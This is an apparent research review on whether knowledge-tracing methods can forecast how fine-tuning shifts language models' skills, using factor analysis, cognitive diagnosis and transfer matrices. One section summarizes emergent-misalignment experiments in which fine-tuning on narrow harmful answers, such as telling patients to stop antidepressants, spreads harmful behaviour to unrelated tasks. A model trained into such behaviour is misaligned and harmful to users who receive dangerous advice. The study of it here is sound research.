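Most work that combines knowledge tracing with language models uses the models to trace human students. *A Systematic Review of Knowledge Tracing and Large Language Models in Education* (Cho, AlMamlook and Gharaibeh, 2024) reviews 67 studies and discusses three roles for language models: helping with general problems in knowledge tracing, fixing weaknesses in particular tracers, and acting as tracers themselves. The learner is a human student in all three. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a more recent work on the third role, the best of four language models predicted students' answers with 56.2% accuracy,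 compared with 51.3% for always predicting a right answer.

A smaller group of papers does trace the language model, during reinforcement learning. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate hidden Markov model to each training problem. A problem is unsolved, partly solved or fully solved, depending on whether the language model gets none, some or all of its attempts right. Suppose a problem is now partly solved, and the estimated chances for the next step are 10% for unsolved, 60% for partly solved and 30% for fully solved. If the language model doesn't attempt the problem at that step, the hidden Markov model applies its transition rule to these probabilities to estimate the chances for the step after.

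This resembles BKT, except that Mao and colleagues let every problem's state change at every training step, whereas in BKT a skill changes only when the student practices it. Training on other problems can therefore help or hurt performance on a given problem, but the tracer doesn't record which problem caused the change, so it could not predict the effect of switching to a different dataset.

The results of Mao and colleagues also suggest that the rule by which practice changes mastery shifts as the model learns, contrary to the premise that it is stable. The tracer estimates its transition probabilities during training and gives less weight to old observations. Its predictions became less accurate when they weighted all observations equally.

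*BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's results on some problems to help estimate its success rate on others. It places the current model between a weak reference model and a strong one. Suppose the reference models score 20% and 80% on a batch of problems, and the current model scores 50%, halfway between them. On another problem, which the weak model solves 10% of the time and the strong one 70%, the method estimates a 40% success rate for the current model.

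The method can therefore estimate performance on problems the model hasn't attempted recently, but it treats the model as having a single ability. If training improves that ability, the estimate rises for every problem on which the strong reference model does better. The method can't represent a model that gets better at mathematics and worse at coding. Shen and colleagues found that these indirect estimates helped early in training but became less reliable later.

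In *What to Practice Next?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use multidimensional item response theory to trace several abilities at once in language model agents practicing household and shopping tasks in simulated environments. As in tutoring, they treat each attempt as both an assessment and an intervention. But the agents improve by storing lessons from past attempts and using them later, without any fine-tuning of their weights.

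Zhang and colleagues also don't measure how much the agent's abilities really change. A success can raise the estimate by revealing an ability the agent already had, and they acknowledge that changes in the estimate reflect both this kind of revision and their model's assumptions about learning. Abilities drift at random in the tracer's equations, regardless of which task the agent practices. A separate model predicts how the estimates will change after each task. Agents that practiced tasks chosen this way did better on new tasks than agents that practiced random ones, but a method can choose useful practice tasks without forecasting transfer accurately.

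Jin and Ren come closer to the forecasting problem with a table of how much each fine-tuning task makes a model forget each of many earlier examples. For a new task, one of their methods measures forgetting on just 30 examples, finds previous tasks with a similar pattern, and uses their results to predict forgetting on the remaining examples. The method forecasts effects on material outside the new training set, but it first needs at least a few steps of training on the new task. All the runs in a table also start from the same model, so they don't form a sequence of episodes that a tracer could model.

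Liu and colleagues have data that would allow a small first test. To create varied starting points for their experiments, they put each of 15 runs through eight short training episodes, two on each of four synthetic tasks. They measured performance in mathematics, code, science, reading and general text at the start and after every episode, which gives 120 before-and-after comparisons. An additive tracer would have to estimate 20 effects from these, one for each combination of training task and measure. A developer could fit the tracer to four of the five model families and check whether it predicts the changes in the fifth better than a forecast of no change.

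## Whether a few latent skills explain language models' scores

Shared skills would give a knowledge-tracing model far fewer effects to estimate, but only if a few latent skills explain performance across many tasks and someone can work out which skills each task needs. These are the analogy's first two premises.

Public leaderboards allow a check of both premises because they list the scores of thousands of language models on the same tests. But these scores only show how models differ from one another, and a forecaster needs to know how training changes a single model.

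### From a table of scores to latent skills

Factor analysis infers skills from the correlations between tests. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then assumes that

score = loading₁ × skill₁ + loading₂ × skill₂ + … + a part specific to the test

A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a skill. If the skills are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each skill. The first two columns of numbers below give the loadings of four imaginary tests.

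| Test | Calculation | Reading | General ability | Calculation over reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Summarizing | 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

Arithmetic and algebra correlate at 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), while arithmetic and summarizing are uncorrelated. Word problems correlate with both arithmetic (0.48) and summarizing (0.45). Factor analysis estimates the loadings from such correlations. The squared loadings for word problems add up to 0.61, so the two skills account for 61% of the variation in those scores. The other 39% is specific to the test and includes measurement error.

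The last two columns describe the same tests using two different skills, the rescaled sum and difference of the original two. These loadings produce exactly the same correlations, so we can't tell from the scores whether models differ in calculation and reading, or in general ability and a leaning toward calculation. Switching between such descriptions is called rotation. A common procedure, varimax, picks the rotation in which each skill has a few large loadings and many small ones. This makes the skills easier to name but doesn't improve the fit.

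### How many skills the studies found

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied factor analysis to language models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a related method that also accounts for each model's size and amount of training data.

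| Study | Models | Tests | Skills | Basis for the number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 varied tasks | 8 | Enough to cover 85% of the variation |
| Cai and colleagues | 285, from 170 families | 12 benchmarks | 4 | AIC, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of reasoning puzzles | 5 | Comparison with random data |

The eight skills that Maimon and colleagues found account for at least 62% of the variation on every task. To test how much the skills depended on the data, they repeated the analysis with some of it left out and measured the angle between the old and new skills, where 0 degrees means no change and 90 degrees means nothing in common. The skills shifted by less than 14 degrees when 30% of the models were left out, and by at most 2.4 degrees when any one task was. But they shifted by 43 to 60 degrees when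 the analysis used six or seven skills instead of eight. Maimon and colleagues take this as a sign that eight is the right number, but a researcher who had chosen seven would have described the same models quite differently.

They also concluded that seven of the eight skills depend more on specialized training than on model size. For instance, Phi-4 leads on the skill they call "precision and fidelity", and its developers trained it on synthetic step-by-step solutions in mathematics and logic. The exception is truthful instruction-following, which has a correlation of 0.72 with size, mainly because Gemini 1.5 Pro scores far above every other model.

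This would be encouraging for a forecaster, since it suggests that particular kinds of data affect particular skills. But Maimon and colleagues came up with the explanations after ranking the models on each skill, by looking at how developers had trained the leading ones. An appendix to the paper also lists two quite different models, Command R and BLOOMZ-3B, as leaders on the precision skill. The open models in the study had only 2 to 27 billion parameters, too narrow a range for size to make much difference.

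Kearns reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A standard factor analysis of the puzzle scores produced one dominant skill, accounting for 72% of the variation shared by the puzzles. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in this skill. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "artificial general ability", but Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns's thesis proposes a model in which size helps determine each skill. In that model, three skills replace the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

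However, this model differs from the standard one both by including size and by converting scores to a log-odds scale, as item response theory does. When Kearns converted the scores but left out size, the three largest shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore broke up the dominant skill, and adding size made almost no difference. This is plausible because raw scores bunch together near the top and bottom of a test, which can make tests of different difficulty look as if they measure different things.

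The conversion also improved the fit. It lowered RMSEA, a standard measure of error, from 0.088 to 0.062. Values up to 0.06 count as excellent. Adding size raised RMSEA to 0.068 but improved the AIC.

The two studies may disagree about size partly because of rotation. Suppose size completely determined general ability, and varimax rotation spread that ability evenly over eight uncorrelated skills. Each skill would then correlate with size at only 1/√8, or about 0.35. Someone who looked at the skills one at a time could easily conclude that size hardly mattered.

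Cai and colleagues deal with rotation by deciding in advance what the skills are. They require four benchmarks to depend on one skill each: MATH (competition mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), HellaSwag (common sense) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles). The other eight benchmarks can draw on any mixture of the four. Each model's level on a skill is then

skill = family effect + a × log(size) + b × log(training data) + c × log(size) × log(training data)

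A family is a group of models with similar architecture and pretraining. The coefficients for parameters (a) and data (b) are 0.43 and 0.77 for mathematics, and 0.84 and 0.38 for common sense. Mathematics is therefore more strongly associated with data, and common sense with parameters. This is some evidence that the two skills are distinct, because a single general ability would depend on size and data in the same proportions on every benchmark.

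The first premise is therefore fairly accurate as a description of how models differ. In all three studies, a few skills account for most of the variation, but the skills identified differ from study to study.

### Yes-or-no mastery profiles

Cognitive diagnosis models come closer to BKT. Many of them describe each learner by a list of skills that the learner either has or lacks, and they use a task-skill map to connect the list to the answers. In the DINA model, a question requires every skill that the map lists for it:

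P(correct) = 1 − slip, if the learner has all the listed skills

P(correct) = guess, if the learner lacks any of them

Slip and guess mean the same as in BKT, but each question has its own values. Suppose a question needs algebra and counting, with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. A learner with both skills has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, while a learner with only one has a 0.2 chance, the same as a learner with neither.

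Under this rule, training that teaches algebra to a language model raises its chance of answering this question correctly from 0.2 to 0.9 if it already has counting, but doesn't change its score if it lacks counting. Two checkpoints with equal scores could therefore respond very differently to the same dataset. The multidimensional item response formula predicts a smoother pattern, in which better algebra always helps at least a little on a question that uses it.

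*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) applied DINA to 2,765 language models' answers to 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH. It used 28 skills, which allow 2²⁸ (about 268 million) skill profiles. The program updates one skill of one model at a time, so it doesn't have to compare all the profiles.

To make the task-skill map, they first used an embedding model to group problems with similar text and solutions, mostly within the benchmark's seven official categories, and had Gemini 3 Pro describe the skill each group shared. This gave every problem one skill. The program then used the language models' answers to revise the map. For each problem and skill, it compared how likely the answers were if the problem required the skill and if it didn't, and weighed the result against its confidence in the original map. If that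 confidence is 90%, the answers must be more than 9 times as likely with a change as without it, a ratio that thousands of answers can easily produce.

The revised map kept most of the original grouping but added skills to some problems and moved others to a different skill. A problem's text is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the skills it needs.

The mastery profiles are harder to verify. In simulations with 3,000 models, 1,000 problems and 30 skills, which is close to the size of the real dataset, Liu and colleagues recovered 98% of the individual yes-or-no entries when slip and guess were both 0.3, but they got all 30 skills right for only 61% of the models. When slip and guess were both 0.2, they got all 30 right for 98% of the models. They also cite a theorem that guarantees accurate recovery with enough data, but it requires every possible profile to occur among the models,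 which is impossible with 2,765 models and 268 million profiles. The evidence that the method recovers profiles accurately therefore comes from the simulations, in which the learners follow the DINA rule, and real language models may not follow it.

### What an automatic task-skill map can connect

Arda and colleagues built the map of 100 skills from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, and their model gives each skill a mastery value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. One of its main advantages is that its estimates stay consistent across training runs. When they retrained it from a different random start, its estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 with the first set. For IRTNet, a competing model that learns its own dimensions without a map, the correlation was about zero, rising to between 0.10 and 0.43 when they rotated one set of results to match the other as closely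 as possible.

Consistent estimates don't show that the map is correct, however. The map fixes in advance which questions define each skill, so the estimates would probably be consistent even if many of its entries were wrong. On questions that neither model was trained on, IRTNet predicted individual answers slightly better, with an AUC about 0.03 higher. But the model with the map predicted scores within each benchmark better. On MATH, its predicted scores correlated at 0.98 with the real ones, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet.

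The map also limits which forecasts are possible. Thirty of the 100 skills appear in only one of the five benchmarks, and 13 of these appear only in IFEval. When Arda and colleagues left IFEval out of the training data, their system got worse at choosing which language model to use for IFEval's questions, because it had no information about those skills. Likewise, a developer can't use a map to predict how mathematics training will affect a test that shares no skills with it, because the map would imply zero transfer, as BKT does.

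The second premise is good enough to work with. Researchers can now produce reasonable maps for thousands of questions without paying experts to write them, but they have to treat the entries as guesses that later data might overturn.

### Related models and borrowed names

The studies also disagree because leaderboards contain many fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models, and a standard factor analysis treats each version as a separate observation. If hundreds of developers fine-tune a base model that is strong in both mathematics and science, the correlation between those subjects rises, and the analysis may combine them into one skill.

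Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from an earlier version of the leaderboard, cutting it from 3,862 models to 591. Kearns dropped only models with missing results. The leaderboard covers 64 architectures. If the 4,395 models were split equally among 64 groups, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the formula for effective sample size implies that they would carry about as much information as 126 independent models.

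Cai and colleagues partly correct for this by giving all models in a family a shared effect. But they treat a base model and its fine-tuned version as two unrelated families, because they consider the effect of fine-tuning hard to predict. That's sensible for their purposes, but it leaves out the relationship that a developer wants to forecast.

The names of the skills can also mislead. Maimon and colleagues asked language models to name each skill based on the tasks with the largest loadings, then edited the suggestions. One skill was named "social and ethical judgment". Its largest loading is 0.38, on a test of spotting toxic comments, so it accounts for about 14% of the variation in that test. Its next-largest positive loading is 0.33, on MMLU, a broad academic exam. A developer who expected training on ethical dilemmas to raise this skill would be relying more on its name than on the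 data.

Maimon and colleagues found that different prompts led to the same interpretations of the skills, but the language models could have given the same poor description each time. The skills may depend on answer format more than their names suggest, since tasks that ask for a category mostly load on three of the eight skills, and tasks that ask for written text mostly load on three others.

### Predicting scores on an unseen benchmark

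Latent skills can be useful for prediction even without good names, as in the observational scaling laws that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computing power or data used to train it. For an observational one, researchers reduce each model's scores on several benchmarks to a few numbers, then fit a curve relating those numbers to performance on a new benchmark. They can fit the curve to weaker models and use it to predict how stronger ones will do.

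Ruan and colleagues computed the numbers with principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but has no separate term for the part of a score specific to one test. According to Kearns, three components captured 96.7% of the variation in the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks.

Kearns compared this method with the factor model that includes size. Each of the 19 sets of puzzles served in turn as the new benchmark, and the methods estimated skills from the other 18. Each method was then fitted to the lowest 80% of scores on the new benchmark and used to predict the highest 20% from the estimated skills. The average squared error was 1.16 for the factor model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

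Both skill-based methods predicted better than model size did on all 19 sets, so a model's other scores clearly contain information that its size does not. The evidence that factor analysis predicts better than principal components is much weaker. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and one set, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of it.

The other studies had similar success. Maimon and colleagues ran 12 models on a new task and used the results to predict the scores of the remaining 48. On tasks that resembled the existing ones, the predictions correlated with the real scores at above 0.85. Predictions for the newest models were worse. With skills estimated from 48 older models, the squared error was 0.10 for older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for newer ones, where always guessing the average would give about 1.

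Cai and colleagues predicted the scores of larger models from smaller members of the same family, and nearly all the real scores fell inside the predicted 95% intervals. The intervals were wide for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Scores on these two tests don't rise smoothly with model size.

A developer could use such methods to reduce testing. Arda and colleagues estimated a new language model's profile from 20 well-chosen questions, and their predictions of its benchmark scores were off by an average of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points when they had no answers from the model.

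The program uses correlations between skills across thousands of models, so a right answer on one skill also raises its estimates for others. This works well for a typical model but could fail for one just fine-tuned on mathematics, because the program would raise its estimate of the model's coding skill even if that skill had not changed.

### Differences between models and changes within one

As with the strong and weak students, two subjects can be correlated without any transfer between them. Suppose half the models on a leaderboard were pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code and score 80% in both subjects, while the other half were pretrained on little of either and score 40%. Factor analysis would explain both scores with a single skill. If someone then fine-tunes one of the weaker models on mathematics and raises its mathematics score to 60%, the single skill implies that its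 coding score has also risen to 60%, even though no model on the leaderboard had only one of the two kinds of data.

The part of a score that is specific to one test causes a further problem. If training changes a model without changing the loadings, then

change in score = loading₁ × change in skill₁ + loading₂ × change in skill₂ + … + change in the specific part

In the first example, suppose fine-tuning raises the word-problem score by one standard deviation. If a forecaster knows only this and assumes that changes follow the same pattern as differences between models, the best guess is that arithmetic rises by 0.48 standard deviations and summarizing by 0.45, which are their correlations with the word-problem score. But if the model has learned only the format of the word problems, the whole gain is in the specific part and the other two scores don't change.

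Some evidence suggests that the changes from fine-tuning follow a different pattern from the differences between models. Across the models Kearns studied, the sets of puzzles had an average correlation of 0.64, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at most of the others. If fine-tuning followed the same pattern, nearly all skills should rise together. But Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions had higher average mastery on 38 skills and lower on 36. Most of these differences were small, and only 14 were statistically significant after correction for the number of skills. Eleven of the 14 were gains, mostly in following instructions, and the three losses were at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

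Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Yi-1.5 family, where the chat models were clearly better than the base models at following instructions but differed little on the other three skills. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, since developers use different data and methods for instruction tuning and may have changed several things at once. But both suggest that instruction tuning improves a narrow set of skills, even though models that are strong in one skill tend to be strong in others.

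Models differ partly because their developers trained them on different data, as Maimon and colleagues emphasize. Leaderboard scores therefore partly reflect training data, and skills inferred from them may still help predict the effects of fine-tuning. They would probably be a good guide if developers had varied one kind of data at a time, but developers tend to change size, architecture and data mixture together, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of each.

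A forecaster can therefore rely on a few latent skills to predict one model's scores from those of other models, but can't assume that the same skills describe how training changes a model's scores. Testing this would require fine-tuning copies of a single checkpoint on many different tasks, applying factor analysis to the changes in their scores, and comparing the loadings with those from the leaderboard.

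## How fine-tuning on one task changes performance on others

Several groups have directly measured how training changes a single model by fine-tuning copies of the same checkpoint on different tasks and testing every copy on all the tasks. These experiments also test the analogy's third premise, that practice changes mastery by a stable rule.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on mathematics, another on coding and a third on reading. The developer tests each copy on all three and subtracts the original model's scores. This gives a transfer matrix, in percentage points:

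| Trained on | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +12 | +4 | −3 |
| Coding | +1 | +15 | 0 |
| Reading | −1 | −5 | +8 |

Transfer between mathematics and coding is asymmetric, since mathematics training raises the coding score by 4 points but coding training raises the mathematics score by only 1. Reading training lowers the coding score by 5 points. This is negative transfer, which researchers often call forgetting when the model could already do the task.

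Some of these numbers could be noise. Suppose the coding test has 400 questions, and after training on reading, the model newly fails 13% of them and newly passes 8%. The 5-point loss then has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is probably real, but a 1-point change with a similar number of changed answers could easily be chance. Differences between training runs add more noise. Every entry in a column also subtracts the same starting score, so if the original model scored low on the coding test by chance, every kind of training will seem better for coding than it is.

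A change in a benchmark score combines gains and losses on individual questions. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B on synthetic data lowered its score on the MATH benchmark from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, so roughly 2.6% must have gone the other way. Whatever the cause, the share of problems that go from right to wrong can never be smaller than the net loss, which was 6.5 points here. The paper nonetheless treats the fact that this share was larger as support for its view that the model forgot knowledge.

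Researchers also differ in what they count as noise. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested how well training transferred between four materials-science tasks. They called a change significant if it exceeded one standard deviation of the original model's results, a threshold that noise alone would exceed about a third of the time. Even so, most changes on tasks the models had not trained on fell below the threshold, and some of those above it are probably due to chance.

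### Testing a task before and after training on it

A transfer matrix measures performance on task B right after training on task A. Other researchers train a model on A and then on B to find out whether training on A first helps it learn B. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* that earlier work on how vision tasks are related mostly took the second approach.

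Direct transfer and the head start can have opposite signs. Suppose a model scores 50% on B, and training it on A lowers this to 45%. Direct transfer is then −5 points. If training the original model on B would raise its score to 70%, but training it on A and then B raises it to 75%, the head start is +5 points. A developer who plans to release the model after training on A needs to know the direct transfer, but the head start is more useful if they plan to train it on B next.

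One reason they can differ is that a model's score can fall without the model losing the ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which scores fell mainly because the model got worse at following instructions. It also cites Kotha and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it is facing, rather than erasing its abilities. A little training on B might repair problems like these.

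Harmful behavior can also be easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 training sets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each set had 4,100 prompts with harmful answers, such as telling a patient they can simply stop taking an antidepressant. Askin and colleagues also wrote good answers to the same prompts.

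Researchers fine-tuned models on the harmful answers from one dataset, then on the good answers from another. Good answers from almost any dataset brought the rate of harmful behavior close to zero, whichever dataset had caused it. The same good answers could hardly have improved the original models, which rarely misbehaved. The effect of fine-tuning on a dataset therefore depends on the model's earlier training, and a knowledge-tracing model that assigns each dataset one fixed effect would miss this.

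### Comparing gains on easy and hard tests

Sachdeva and colleagues fine-tuned models that process both images and text on 13 perception tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. The starting scores differed, so they divided each change by the room left for improvement:

Perfection Gap Factor = (score after − score before) / (ceiling − score before)

With a ceiling of 95%, the measure is 0.60 for a rise from 90% to 93%, but only 0.18 for a rise from 40% to 50%. Losses from scores near the ceiling also count heavily. With a ceiling of 99%, a fall from 98% to 97% gives −1. The paper's example lists this as −0.50, which doesn't match its formula. The measure can't exceed 1, but on a test with 200 questions it can fall as low as −199.

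The choice of measure affects which gains look large. On the log-odds scale of item response theory, a rise from 90% to 93% is almost equal to a rise from 40% to 50% (0.39 and 0.41).

*Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) compares the gain from training on one language with the gain from training on an equal amount of data in the target language. In the three-task example, transfer from mathematics to coding would be 4/15, or 0.27, if the datasets were the same size. This ratio accounts for some tests being easier to improve than others, but it becomes unstable if training on the target itself barely helps.

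Sachdeva and colleagues trained models for different lengths of time on different tasks. They used 100 steps for detecting synthetic images and more than 15,000 steps, covering 250,000 examples, for counting objects. Longer training produced more transfer in their experiments, so some tasks may appear to have little effect on others only because the training was short.

### Transfer follows the kind of task more than the topic

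Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of their 12 training sets and measured how often it gave harmful answers on each of the 12 tests. The table averages the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, first by kind of request and then by subject.

| Training data | Harmful answers across all tests |
|---|---|
| Tutoring | 62.7% |
| Advice | 52.3% |
| Critique | 46.7% |
| Summarization | 24.2% |
| Finance | 47.9% |
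| Medicine | 46.1% |
| Sports | 45.5% |

How far the harm spread depended heavily on the kind of request in the training data and very little on its subject. Harmful answers were usually most common on tests with the same kind of request as the training data. The wording of individual test prompts also mattered, because some leave more room for a plausible but harmful answer.

Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could control how similar the tasks and subjects were. They trained a small model on tasks such as picking an item from a sequence by its position or frequency. Each task had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labeled one misaligned. They then trained the model to give the misaligned answer on one task in one subject. The share of misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five subjects, including one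 almost unrelated to the training subject. On the other tasks, it rose by about 0 to 78 points.

The materials-science results fit this pattern. All four tasks were about materials, but transfer was strongest between the two with numerical answers. One was predicting a material's bandgap, which determines how well it conducts electricity, and the other was predicting its dielectric constant, which describes its response to an electric field. Training GPT-4.1 on bandgaps cut its typical error on dielectric constants from 16 to 7.9. Training Mixtral-8x7B on dielectric constants cut its error on bandgaps from 1.7 to 1.3 electronvolts. Training on either property did little to improve performance on classifying crystals or completing facts from a database.

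Venugopal and colleagues suggest that both numerical tasks rely on the same knowledge of how a material's composition determines its properties. But the error before fine-tuning was 16, compared with 1.8 for the best fine-tuned model, so the original model may sometimes have guessed far too high. Training on bandgaps, which are typically small numbers, could have corrected that without teaching the model anything about materials.

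The evidence is weaker for ordinary benchmarks. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) studied nine language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice benchmarks in 11 languages, or 44 benchmark-language combinations. They fine-tuned each model on up to 300 examples from one combination, repeated this three times, and tested the results on all the others. Training on the same benchmark in a different language raised scores by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 0.81 for a different benchmark in the same language.

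That advantage comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating common misconceptions. Training on it in another language raised the score by 3.91 points. The gains on the other three benchmarks were 0.69, 0.41 and −0.03, an average of 0.36. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark for which the models trained on the full text of questions and answers instead of only the answer letter, so the training format may explain some of its gain.

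These studies raise a problem for task-skill maps that list only subject skills such as algebra. To predict transfer, a map probably also needs to record what the model has to do with the material, such as explaining it, summarizing it or estimating a number.

### Tests that gain from almost anything

The next table shows how much training on one benchmark changed scores on another in the same language, in percentage points. ARC-Challenge covers school science, HellaSwag common sense, and Global-MMLU academic knowledge.

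| Trained on | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | −0.15 | +0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | – | −0.43 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | −0.01 | – |

Global-MMLU gains from every other benchmark, but training on it barely affects the others. The nine entries outside its column average only 0.15 points.

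Dymkiewicz and colleagues think Global-MMLU may benefit from knowledge and reasoning that models learn from the other benchmarks. But training on Global-MMLU in another language raised its score by only 0.69 points. Shared knowledge can hardly explain why school science questions helped more than Global-MMLU's own questions in translation. The Global-MMLU training set was smaller, with 215 examples instead of 300, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

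For transfer between benchmarks in the same language, the choice of test accounts for 49% of the variance, the model for 9% and the training data for only 2%. The remaining 41% is noise and effects specific to particular combinations. A forecaster could therefore do fairly well by predicting that each test's score will change by its usual amount, whatever the training data. This is a stronger baseline than predicting no change, and a method that beats only the no-change baseline may capture nothing about how tasks are related.

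Languages show a similar asymmetry. Training in Portuguese raised Spanish scores by 2.99 points, while training in Spanish raised Portuguese scores by 1.50. Across all pairs of languages, those with more similar syntax tended to show more transfer, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between syntactic distance and gain. But syntactic distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why Spanish gained about twice as much as Portuguese.

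### When shared components do harm

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested a version of the idea that if two tasks use the same parts of a model, training on one will help the other. They used four models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters and two datasets for each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

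To find the components behind each task, the researchers compared a model's activity on normal inputs with its activity when they masked the important words. From this they estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer. They kept the 400 most important connections for each dataset and measured how many two datasets shared.

Fine-tuning on one task generally made the model worse at a different task, and performance tended to drop more when the two tasks shared more connections. The correlation between this overlap and the drop in performance was 0.5 in GPT-2 Small and was also positive in the other three models.

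However, overlap explains little of the pattern in Li and colleagues' detailed results. The table shows averages for Llama-3.2-1B and changes from the original model's score.

| Trained on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | Questions, translation | 29% | −81% |
| Translation | Sentiment, questions | 29% | −15% |
| Questions | Sentiment, translation | 27% | −7% |
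| Any of the three | The other dataset for the same task | 34% | +109% |

Training on sentiment hurt performance far more than training on translation did, although the overlap was the same. Sentiment training teaches the model to answer with a short label, so the model may have begun giving labels when it should have translated.

The last row is the clearest evidence that shared components can occur with either gains or losses in performance. The two datasets for the same task overlapped slightly more than datasets for different tasks, yet training on one greatly improved performance on the other. Across all four models, scores rose in 23 of these 24 cases.

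Training on one task can improve or worsen performance on another, as a simple example shows. Suppose an adjustable number inside a model starts at 0, and the error on any task that uses it is the squared distance between the number and the task's ideal value. Task A's ideal value is 1, and training on A moves the number to 0.5. If task B's ideal value is also 1, the error on B falls from 1 to 0.25. If it is −1, the error rises from 1 to 2.25. If B doesn't use the number, its error stays the same. Sharing a component makes transfer possible, but the effect is positive or negative depending on whether both tasks need the component to change in the same direction.

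The multidimensional item response formula covers only the first of these cases if all its weights are positive. To represent the second case, a tracer needs negative weights or effects that can lower some abilities while raising others.

Li and colleagues also tested whether shared components cause the damage. They froze the components that two tasks had in common and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task. In all nine cases, performance on the other task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

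These percentages are relative to the score after ordinary training, so the recovery can be small. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on sentiment, freezing the shared components improved question answering by 42%. If ordinary training had cut a score from 50 to 10, a 42% improvement would bring it back only to about 14. Freezing any part of a model also limits how much training can change it, and Li and colleagues did not test freezing an equal number of unshared components. Their result suggests that changes to shared components contribute to the drop in performance, but not that they matter more than changes elsewhere.

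### How far the patterns carry over

In the language, benchmark and misbehavior results, fine-tuning on one task can affect a second task differently than fine-tuning on the second affects the first. Closely related tasks often help each other. The effect of one particular task on another is much less consistent across models than these general patterns.

Sachdeva and colleagues looked for groups of tasks in which training on any one either helps all the others or hurts them all. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5-VL, recognizing art styles, counting objects and judging spatial relations all hurt one another. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the same three tasks belong to a group of nine that all help one another. Average positive transfer rose with model size, while negative transfer showed no clear trend.

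The smaller groups of tasks that all help one another may not mean much. Sachdeva and colleagues found seven such groups of three in the 3-billion-parameter model, but random signs in a matrix of 13 tasks would produce about four or five. They checked that the signs were stable across training runs, but that doesn't rule out an arbitrary pattern. Some broader tendencies are more convincing. Judging relative depth improved more than average at all three model sizes, and it was also easy to improve in a different model, LLaVA-1.5-13B.

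In "Donors and Recipients", the ranking of which tests benefited most from a given kind of training had little in common from one model to another across the nine models. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared the models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.11 across benchmarks in the same language and 0.03 across languages on the same benchmark.

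Romance languages gain more than Hindi and Bengali on average, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues say that the models agree on these broad tiers. But the tiers seem to be a poor guide to what will happen in an individual model. If all four Romance languages gained more than Hindi and Bengali in every model, and the order were otherwise random, tau would average about 0.26 for training in any language other than these six, which is well above the observed figure.

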